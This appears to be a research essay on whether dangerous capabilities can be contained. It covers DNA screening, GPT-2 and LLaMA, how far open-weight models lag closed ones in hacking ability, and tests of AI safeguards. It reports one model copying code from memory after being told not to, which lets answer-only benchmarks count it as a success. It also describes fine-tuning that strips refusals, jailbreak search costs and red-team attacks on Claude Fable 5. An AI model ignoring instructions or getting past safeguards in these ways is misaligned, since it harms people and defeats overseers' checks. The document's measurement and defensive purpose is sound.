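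The controls could not keep strong encryption from a determined foreign buyer, but they did help keep most ordinary traffic readable. At the turn of the century, encryption still protected only a tiny fraction of the world's communications, though Diffie and Landau attribute this partly to the difficulty of building it into existing systems. The delay left ordinary users with weaker security.

### DNA synthesis

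Biologists can order custom DNA from companies. In 2002 researchers built the poliovirus genome from scratch for $300,000, and the equivalent material now costs under $1,000, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). IFP is a Washington think tank that campaigns for mandatory screening, in which companies check the sequence and the customer before they fill an order.

DNA synthesis companies first screened orders voluntarily. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how a *Guardian* reporter exposed gaps in this screening in 2006 by buying a harmless fragment of smallpox DNA using an invented company name and the address of a London house. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed a faster, cheaper check with no human reviewer, which looked like the start of a race to the bottom. Critics said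 the check was less effective than what many companies already did, and the manufacturers withdrew the proposal within months. Both then helped found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promised human review of suspicious orders. A 2015 study found that most companies were complying with the government's voluntary guidance.

Companies that carefully screened DNA orders were still at a financial disadvantage. DNA kept getting cheaper but expert review of orders did not, so screening took up a growing share of the cost. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 the major companies commonly screened orders but smaller ones did so inconsistently. IFP cites a disputed 2025 study in which many companies shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks, and says that several unpublished tests support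 the study's overall conclusion. Careful companies have repeatedly asked governments to require every company to screen.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that does this for part of the market. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy from certified suppliers, and violators can lose their funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that wants a law covering all buyers, points out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the policy doesn't apply to private labs, companies and individuals. The policy also covers new benchtop machines, which make DNA inside the buyer's own lab, but the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall objects in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, that it leaves out the many machines already in use. Manufacturers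 may offer to buy those back but don't have to.

Screening DNA orders can help even if some companies don't do it. In a model that IFP built with a biosecurity expert, raising the share of companies that screen from 10 to 20 per cent achieves almost nothing, but above 50 or 60 per cent the benefit grows quickly, because an attacker who can't tell which companies screen risks an investigation with every order. A few governments could bring screening to that level, since there are only about 200 makers of gene-length DNA and roughly 70 per cent of them are in the United States, China and the European Union. No known bioweapon has come from synthetic DNA. Screening may be part of the reason, or hardly anyone capable may have tried.

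### GPT-2 and LLaMA

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write realistic paragraphs, and held back the largest version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news. It planned a staged release, publishing larger versions over several months while it and its partners looked for misuse. In August OpenAI said that evidence of harm could still change its plan for the largest version, which had about 1.5 billion weights.

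Gokaslan and Cohen, two researchers at Brown University, and their colleagues trained their own version of GPT-2 at the same size and published its weights before OpenAI released the original. They argued in *OpenGPT-2* that holding a model back works only if others find it hard to reproduce. OpenAI released the original on 5 November, as reported in Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). By then other developers had released larger models too, and OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. The delay lasted about nine months, and for the last part of it anyone who wanted a model like GPT-2 could download one elsewhere.

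Meta lost control of LLaMA much faster. In February 2023 it offered the model's weights to researchers, approving each application individually and giving each recipient a complete copy. The following month someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies quickly spread across the internet, CyberScoop reported. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

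### Chips, weights and orders

The cases differ most in what someone needs in order to make another copy.

| Case | Cost of another copy | Physical bottleneck | Visibility of violations | Number of actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very high, since each bomb needs its own material | Enriched uranium or plutonium | High for tests, lower for secret plants | Nine armed states, plus others that could build a bomb |
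| Encryption software | Almost nothing | None | Low for private copies, high for commercial products | A few large sellers, but anyone with a computer could share it |
| Synthetic DNA | Low and falling | Specialist production of gene-length DNA | Low where the seller doesn't screen | About 200 makers of gene-length DNA |
| GPT-2 | The price of training it again, until someone published weights | Computing power | High, since the Brown team announced its work | Any skilled team with enough computing power |
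| LLaMA | Almost nothing | None for copying; a suitable computer for use | High for the leak, low for later copying | Anyone with the link |

Training a frontier model, like making nuclear material, requires large quantities of something scarce, in this case advanced chips. Suleyman saw some hope in this bottleneck, and governments have used it in their export controls. The data centers that house the chips are also big and use a lot of electricity. But the amount of uranium in a bomb changes little from year to year, while the computing power needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. A chip shortage can therefore hold back competitors at the frontier for longer than it can keep last year's capabilities scarce. Chips also have a huge civilian market, so limits on them meet more commercial resistance than limits on plutonium do.

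Once a model is trained, its weights can cross borders as easily as PGP did. Khan's customers still had years of work ahead after they received designs and parts, whereas someone who steals weights has the finished model. But the largest models need expensive hardware to run, which PGP never did, so their weights are slightly easier to contain than encryption software was.

The provider of a hosted model is more like a DNA synthesis company. It sees each request, can refuse it, and bears costs that a careless rival avoids. The history of DNA screening suggests that such providers can maintain reasonable standards for years without a law, but that stragglers don't adopt them voluntarily. IFP's hopeful result about partial coverage doesn't carry over to published weights, though, because a DNA buyer risks discovery with each new order, while someone who has downloaded a model needs no further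 permission to use it.

Five cases cannot show which of these features matters most, because the cases differ in several ways at once. Nuclear weapons, for example, combine a scarce material with inspections, high costs and weak demand, and removing any one of those might have changed the outcome. Writers also pick their examples already knowing the outcome, and the memorable ones tend to involve a leak or a bomb. Sweden's abandoned nuclear program gets much less attention than Pakistan's successful one, and a technology that researchers quietly decided not to develop may leave no record at all. A count of famous cases therefore probably understates how often restraint works.

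Secrecy can bias the count the other way by hiding failures. Khan's network sold centrifuge technology for years before the public learned of it, so anyone judging nuclear containment in the mid-1990s would have missed those sales. The verdict also depends on the date, since export controls on encryption looked like a success in 1990 but not later.

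## How quickly restricted capabilities become widely available

For earlier technologies, there are only a handful of dates on which a restriction failed. With language models, researchers can repeatedly measure the delay before a restricted capability becomes widely available, because they can run the same tests on open-weight and closed models. They calculate this capability lag by taking an open-weight model's score and finding how much earlier a closed model first reached it.

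*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a recent example. On 4 November 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337 on an index that puts models from different years on one scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. By 3 December nobody had published the weights of a better model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows every day until a better open-weight model appears, so its average over all days is higher than its average over release days.

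Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind the frontier at its release in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind at release and Moonshot's Kimi K3 95. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December 2026. The lag fell across the three Chinese releases, from 130 days to 95 to 64, but three releases are weak evidence of a trend.

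### Two measurements of general ability

The longest series comes from Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one index. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

It repeated the exercise in May 2026 with a somewhat different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, as mentioned earlier. Four months is well inside the interval around the earlier three-month estimate, so the increase is weak evidence that the gap had widened.

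Epoch AI used a generous rule for what counts as catching up. Because scores are noisy, it recalculated the index many times from resampled test results, and an open-weight model had to beat the closed model in only 5 per cent of those runs. If the open-weight model's best-estimate score had to be strictly higher, the lag would be six months. The average difference in ability was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

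### Hacking

The most detailed measurements are of hacking ability. In July 2026 AISI published tests of two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.AI and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, which test single skills and range from novice level to work that needs ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months before it.

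AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks from start to finish. The attack on one network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking.

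AISI estimates the overall lag at four to seven months. Its earlier internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 found a lag of six to ten months. AISI trusts the network results less than the narrow-task results because they come from only a few networks, and because a model may stall due to poor planning as well as poor hacking skills.

Later that July, AISI tested Kimi K3 together with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models.

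Kimi K3 was further behind at writing exploits, which are programs that turn a software flaw into a working attack. ExploitBench, a public benchmark, gives a model 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and awards credit for each stage towards a full exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. But it never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached that stage for 20 of the flaws on average.

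Average progress can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven of ten. If Kimi K3's true success rate were one in ten and its attempts were independent, 22 attempts would give it about a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. But ten attempts are too few to establish that rate, and the result is compatible with anything from under 1 per cent to over 40 per cent. The test network also had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberate way in. UK AISI and CAISI tested the US models with their outer safeguards switched off, so the comparison measures ability, not what an ordinary customer could get those models to do.

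Two other studies found similar lags. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used 291 hacking tasks and found that open models trailed by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In October 2026, Epoch AI published an index of hacking ability alone. The best open-weight model on it, GLM-5.3, which Z.AI released in August, was six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

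### Why the estimates differ

Different tests can give very different lags for the same model. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4-Pro, CAISI (2026) put the lag higher than AISI did. CAISI has also published an *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). For GLM-5.3, The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* gives the US government's estimate.

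| Open-weight model | Tester and type of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | Epoch AI, general ability | None |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Raschka, general ability | 71 days |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | AISI, narrow hacking tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI, overall ability | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI, narrow hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
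| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall ability | 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | US government, hacking | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, hacking | 6–7 months |

Llama 3.1 405B shows how much the measured gap between open and closed models depends on the choice of benchmarks. On Epoch AI's index, it matched the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Raschka's figure of 71 days counts from the release of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up*, no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out.

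The measured lag depends even more on whether a benchmark is public or private. Public benchmark questions can end up in a model's training data, and a developer can tune its model until the score improves. A comparison across 17 benchmarks, with about 110 data points, found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The lag on both kinds had been growing since early 2025.

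CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of very hard science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Training on the test may not fully explain the smaller gap on GPQA Diamond, because models near the top of a scale have little room to differ. Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the original. Some benchmarks meant to be private have also been partly exposed to developers of closed models.

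In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tries to correct for benchmarks making models look better than they are. He thinks Kimi K3 was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, while Raschka's index gives 95 days. Mowshowitz's figure is a judgement, but it is consistent with private tests of other models.

Long tasks usually show larger lags than short ones, partly because small differences in accuracy compound over many steps. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time completes about 52 per cent of attacks, while one that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes about 19 per cent. But task length doesn't explain everything. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, used data on how long a task models can complete and estimated a lag of only 4.4 months, according to Tom's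 Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy.

The lag also varies by type of skill, so a single figure for it is an average across skills. On a test of following furniture assembly from photographs, open-weight models trailed by about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

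All these figures also depend on which closed models are counted. Epoch AI's index includes only models with enough public test results, and Raschka considers only publicly available ones. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they didn't release, so the time from when an ability first exists to when anyone can download it may be longer than the published lag. For example, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected defenders in April 2026. A tester who leaves it out will date its abilities from a later public release and measure a shorter lag.

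The date used for the open model can also vary, because developers often sell access before they publish the weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro to paying customers on 23 October (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), 12 days before it released the weights. For someone who only needs the model's answers, the lag behind Claude Fable 5.1 was therefore 52 days rather than 64. Z.AI likewise announced GLM-5.3 about two weeks before it planned to publish the weights (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

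### Z.AI's scores for GLM-5.3

The lag looks smallest in developers' own test results. When Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it reported that the model scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, compared with 83.8 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 83.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Those scores show no lag, but Z.AI also reported that GLM-5.3 scored well below Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, with 54.4 per cent against 78 per cent.

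Independent tests agree more with the ExploitBench result than with the CyberGym one. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's runs of ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview, a closed model Anthropic had announced in April, did so in 56. Z.AI's own score of 54.4 is also close to the 57.2 that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, although the two may have run the benchmark differently. Results can vary widely with set-up; Mythos Preview's 56 successes are about 14 per cent of attempts, while the best models in the joint British and American test succeeded on about half the flaws.

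Anthropic sells closed models and had restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, so it has an interest in showing that an unrestricted rival is dangerous. But its comparison is consistent with the US government's estimate of about four months. Irregular, a security research firm, found a wider gap on long attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical set, according to The Straits Times. Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly copied code from memory after being told not to. It reached correct answers this way, so a benchmark that checks only the answers would count them as successes.

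Z.AI's claims about its previous model, GLM-5.2, were further from the independent results. Z.AI placed the model's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

Z.AI said that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from a large body of text (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). On Anthropic's internal exploit benchmark, GLM-5.2 succeeded at none of the tasks, while GLM-5.3, announced two months later, took full control of the target program in 4 of 100. If Z.AI's account is right, a developer behind the leaders can give its model a new hacking ability without paying for another large training run.

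### What it takes to run an open-weight model

Open-weight models are often much cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, one attempt at a simulated network cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the same comparison between Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro, the costs were $12.50 and $0.28.

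AISI gave every model the same amount of text to work with, regardless of price. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times. The extra runs help with tasks that a model sometimes completes, as Kimi K3 did with The Last Ones. They are much less useful if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

The price advantage of the strongest open-weight models has narrowed. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). Willison notes that this is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as GPT-6.1 Sol.

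Prices for using models on someone else's servers don't cover running a model privately, which requires suitable hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics processor matched the performance of frontier models within a year. At that pace, an ability that a developer restricts today would be available on a good home computer in about a year.

The largest models have since become far too large for such machines. The Kimi K3 weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the configuration in Mozilla's September 2026 report uses at least 64 specialised processors. Tom's Hardware notes that in that report the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one processor scored 23 points below. It considers both gaps larger than the four months usually quoted for open models in general. Mozilla says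 the largest models are open, but most people who have them cannot run them.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, companies, governments and well-funded groups are the first to gain private control of the model. Everyone else can rent it from a host, and many do. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects developers to hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights. Each host sets its own restrictions, so customers can look for one with fewer.

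### What a lag of months implies for the future

A four-month lag in May means that open-weight models had caught up with the closed models of January, not that they will catch up with May's closed models in September. AISI made this point in July, when it declined to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability it had seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. By Anthropic's figures, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview's exploit results within five months, so the unusually large advance did not give closed developers an unusually long lead. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, conclude that models of the kind Anthropic had expected to spread "have now arrived".

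Forecasts that the lag will soon disappear have been less accurate. In *Prediction*, a post on the blog of the AI company Doubleword, Dborin extended the lag's downward trend to zero and predicted that an open model would match the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Mozilla calculates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in roughly a year, but small changes in either rate would change that date considerably.

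The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that frontier models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At that rate, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks 55 to 36 per cent as long as those frontier models can. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would reduce this to between 40 and 20 per cent. Such a fall is plausible, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the 4.7-month trend. Mowshowitz says Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than its predecessors, "but the months are denser now", meaning that more progress happens in each month.

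Such a lead gives defenders time to prepare, but it does not keep an older ability scarce. A model that can break into a weakly defended network can still do so after a better model appears, and the network's defenses may not have improved. For hacking, premise 1 of the argument for weakening containment is well supported, because by autumn 2026 downloadable models had abilities that only closed models had early that year. None of these studies measured dangerous biological skills, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to anything else.

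The lag may also change for reasons that have little to do with technical skill. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Its *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their many users, but treats the long-term course as depending more on economics than on ability. Someone has to pay for each new model and then choose to give the weights away. If the only open-weight models had been American, the lag on 3 December would have been 177 days, almost twice the actual figure. The short lag therefore depends heavily on a few Chinese companies, and it would lengthen if they kept their best models closed.

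## Tests of how well safeguards hold

Open-weight models now reach restricted abilities within months, but anyone who wants to misuse a model also has to get past its safeguards. Researchers measure how hard that is by trying it themselves. They can retrain an open-weight model, but they usually have to access a hosted model as a customer would, facing refusals, classifiers and monitoring all at once.

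### Refusals once the weights are public

Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly shown that light fine-tuning undoes a model's refusals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that even fine-tuning for harmless purposes can bring out harmful behavior.

OpenAI studied the worst-case risks of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, before publishing them in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then trained the larger gpt-oss model as that attacker might. One round of training removed its refusals. Others made it as good as possible at biology or hacking, using the same training system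 that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

The retrained model refused almost none of the unsafe requests and kept its scores on general tests. On one set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the original model scored about zero because it always refused, while the retrained version scored above 20 per cent, which OpenAI uses as an approximate expert score.

OpenAI based its case for releasing gpt-oss on the limits of the retrained model, which it compared with o3, a closed model it had placed below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. On OpenAI's own biology tests, retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, the two models averaged about the same. The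 extra training barely helped with hacking. Neither model could complete any of five simulated networks without hints, and gpt-oss mostly failed for general reasons, such as using its time poorly or stopping too early.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. The company also found that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most biology tests. Wallace and colleagues say that these findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

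This argument does not depend on OpenAI having trained the model to refuse anything. It holds only while open-weight models are too weak to matter, and Wallace and colleagues say that even small ones could reach the High threshold if progress continues. The study may have underestimated the worst case, because the team had little specialist training material and gave the model only simple tools. But it probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what rival open-weight models could already do, because the team did not retrain those models. OpenAI judged its own product against its own threshold, though SecureBio's results broadly agree.

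Within a year, the best open-weight models became much more capable, so more depended on their refusals. CAISI tested Z.AI's GLM-5.2 as released, without retraining it. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks made little difference. But it refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks from ExploitBench, which mention no criminal purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

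SaferAI, a safety non-profit, got a starker result when GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks (those useful for both good and harmful purposes), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. The two findings on hacking are consistent if GLM-5.2 mainly refuses when a user states a bad intention, which a careful attacker would leave out. Either way, CAISI considers its results a lower bound on misuse because it tested the model without removing its refusals.

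GLM-5.2 held up better against public jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models that CAISI tested. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that another of these models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did badly when its built-in safeguards were attacked on subjects including chemical and biological weapons, hacking and terrorism.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

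Since people can remove a model's refusals once its weights are published, some researchers try to keep the dangerous ability itself out of the weights. The simplest method is data filtering, which means leaving documents on a dangerous subject out of the training data. Someone who removes the refusals then still has to teach the model the subject.

The best-known test of filtering dangerous material out of training data is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and others. A separate paper by Casper and colleagues reports that the filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology and took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model. The filter also removed many harmless documents. O'Brien and Casper worked on both papers, so the second is not an independent assessment of the first.

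Filtering did not work as well in gpt-oss. OpenAI filtered out hazardous biology data and roughly halved several other biological datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced this way. After the team removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss did no worse than o4-mini on biology. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of filtering matter greatly, which seems right. If half the documents on a subject remain, a model can still learn most of what the documents have in common.

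In October 2026, AISI found that filtering training data was effective and selective for open-weight models that work with proteins rather than text, but that it might not withstand fine-tuning. Filtering also removes only knowledge stored in the model, so a model with a web browser can look up some of the missing facts. Browsing was one of the two main sources of improvement when OpenAI retrained gpt-oss for biology.

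Filtering training data suits biology better than hacking. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering works when it removes a whole scientific or technical field, but not for niche topics or simple tendencies such as toxic language. Dangerous biology depends heavily on specialist knowledge, and most users never need advanced virology. But people also use knowledge of how software breaks to protect it, so a model that never learned about security flaws would probably write worse code and miss other people's mistakes.

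Hacking also seems to depend less on any particular set of documents. gpt-oss was held back by a general weakness at long tasks, which developers want to fix for every customer. Similarly, Z.AI credits GLM-5.3's new hacking ability to post-training rather than to a new base model, and filtering the original training text would not have affected post-training.

In tamper-resistant training, the developer trains a model that may already have dangerous knowledge so that later attempts to tune the model for harm fail or take much more work. A related method, unlearning, is meant to remove a subject from what a model has already learned. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any such safeguard, so these methods can at most make misuse laborious. That is a serious limit for a published model, because only one person has to do the work before anyone can copy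 the altered weights. Thousands of models without safeguards are already available.

Unlearning did particularly badly in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026). They used the MaxEnt method to make a model forget four subjects, then fine-tuned it on the forgotten material. The model recovered nearly to the level of one that had never forgotten anything. They conclude that MaxEnt suppresses knowledge without removing it.

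Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), a method developed at the research company AE Studio with Anthropic, sorts dangerous knowledge into removable parts of the model during training. Each layer of the model gets a few extra neurons for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on text about virology, for example, the training mostly changes the virology neurons and often leaves the general ones unchanged. The developer can later delete the virology neurons, which removes most of what the model learned about virology.

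The researchers trained a model with 800 million weights on general text plus virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code, with a removable module for each of the four subjects. Deleting a module worked almost as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and general performance hardly changed. The removal largely held up when the researchers fine-tuned the model to bring the knowledge back. With filtering, a developer that wanted a different mix of abilities for each type of user would have to train each version separately. The four modules can each be kept or deleted, so one training run gives 16 versions.

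GRAM also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. When the team removed the labels from half the training text, filtering left the unlabeled virology in the training data, while GRAM still routed much of it into the virology module.

The largest GRAM model had 5 billion weights, less than a twentieth as many as the larger gpt-oss model. Removal became more effective with size when each model was compared with an unrestricted model of the same size, but the bigger models were still better than the smaller ones at the subjects they were supposed to lack. Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with an attack, and have not yet worked out how to turn such a model into an assistant that follows instructions. Anthropic has not used the method in its products. For an open-weight release, the developer would have to delete the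 modules before publishing, and the result would behave much like a filtered model. Removing cybersecurity knowledge this way would also remove its defensive uses.

### Jailbreaks on hosted models

To misuse a hosted model, an attacker normally has to find a jailbreak. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but they have become harder to find in some areas. Of two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, the newer one took AISI's experts 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse.

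In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research non-profit FAR.AI, AISI's Xander Davies attributes that increase to developers' targeted spending on classifiers and extra training, not to the newer model being more capable. The protection can also be very narrow. On one model, AISI's testers needed about five hours to get past the safeguards against biological misuse, but only about ten minutes to get past those against other kinds of harm.

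In July 2026, FAR.AI compared developers directly in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. The group built a toolkit that automatically combines known types of attack, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four hosted models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, and calculated how much an attacker using the toolkit would spend to find one.

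Finding a universal jailbreak, an attack that works in every field, cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attack on Grok 4.5 that worked only for hacking cost $24. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with the same method would cost more than $14,000. By that estimate, the models with the strongest safeguards would cost at least 240 times as much to break as Grok 4.5, which had the weakest.

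Even $14,000 is not much for a criminal group, let alone a government, and that figure is for an attacker with little skill. FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. But the dollar figures cover only the cost of the search, and a real attacker also risks the developer noticing and closing the account.

FAR.AI argues that everyone is only as secure as the weakest model, because an attacker whom one model refuses can try another. This is true only if the weaker model is also capable enough for the task, which the leaderboard does not measure. FAR.AI also found that every weakness was of a known type that other developers already had a defense against, and this finding is more useful for the argument about competition. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were easy to break because their developers had chosen to invest too little in defenses, and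 a developer under commercial pressure can choose to invest less.

### Claude Fable 5 before and after release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. Its weights are the same as those of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners, but its safeguards are much stronger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that a first screen monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a separate classifier. When the system blocks a hacking request, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Anthropic expected these defenses to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but did not expect them to be unbreakable.

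Before the release, several groups attacked the hacking safeguards.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single hacking questions within hours; later, some steps of longer malicious tasks, but no reliable way to complete one |
| Public competition | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two jailbreaks that each worked on one of the simpler tasks |
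| Private competition | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting an earlier jailbreak, and about five days looking for a universal one | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours on a ransomware task | No jailbreak |
| Unnamed partner | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 exchanges per attempt | 5 per cent of tasks completed |

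The same automated attacker completed 57 per cent of the tasks on Opus 4.8 and 73 per cent on Opus 4.7, so the new safeguards made a large difference. Skill seems to matter more than the number of attempts. Public jailbreaks failed completely on Fable 5, but within hours AISI's experts had a new one that worked on single questions.

The competition results are weaker evidence than you would expect from the number of attempts. Contestants in the public competition attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards rather than Fable 5, and the private competition had far fewer submissions, at 2,000. Neither group could fully automate its attacks or return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. AISI was still testing when the model came out. It warned that its methods were new to this kind of task, so the time it took cannot be used to compare Fable 5 with other models.

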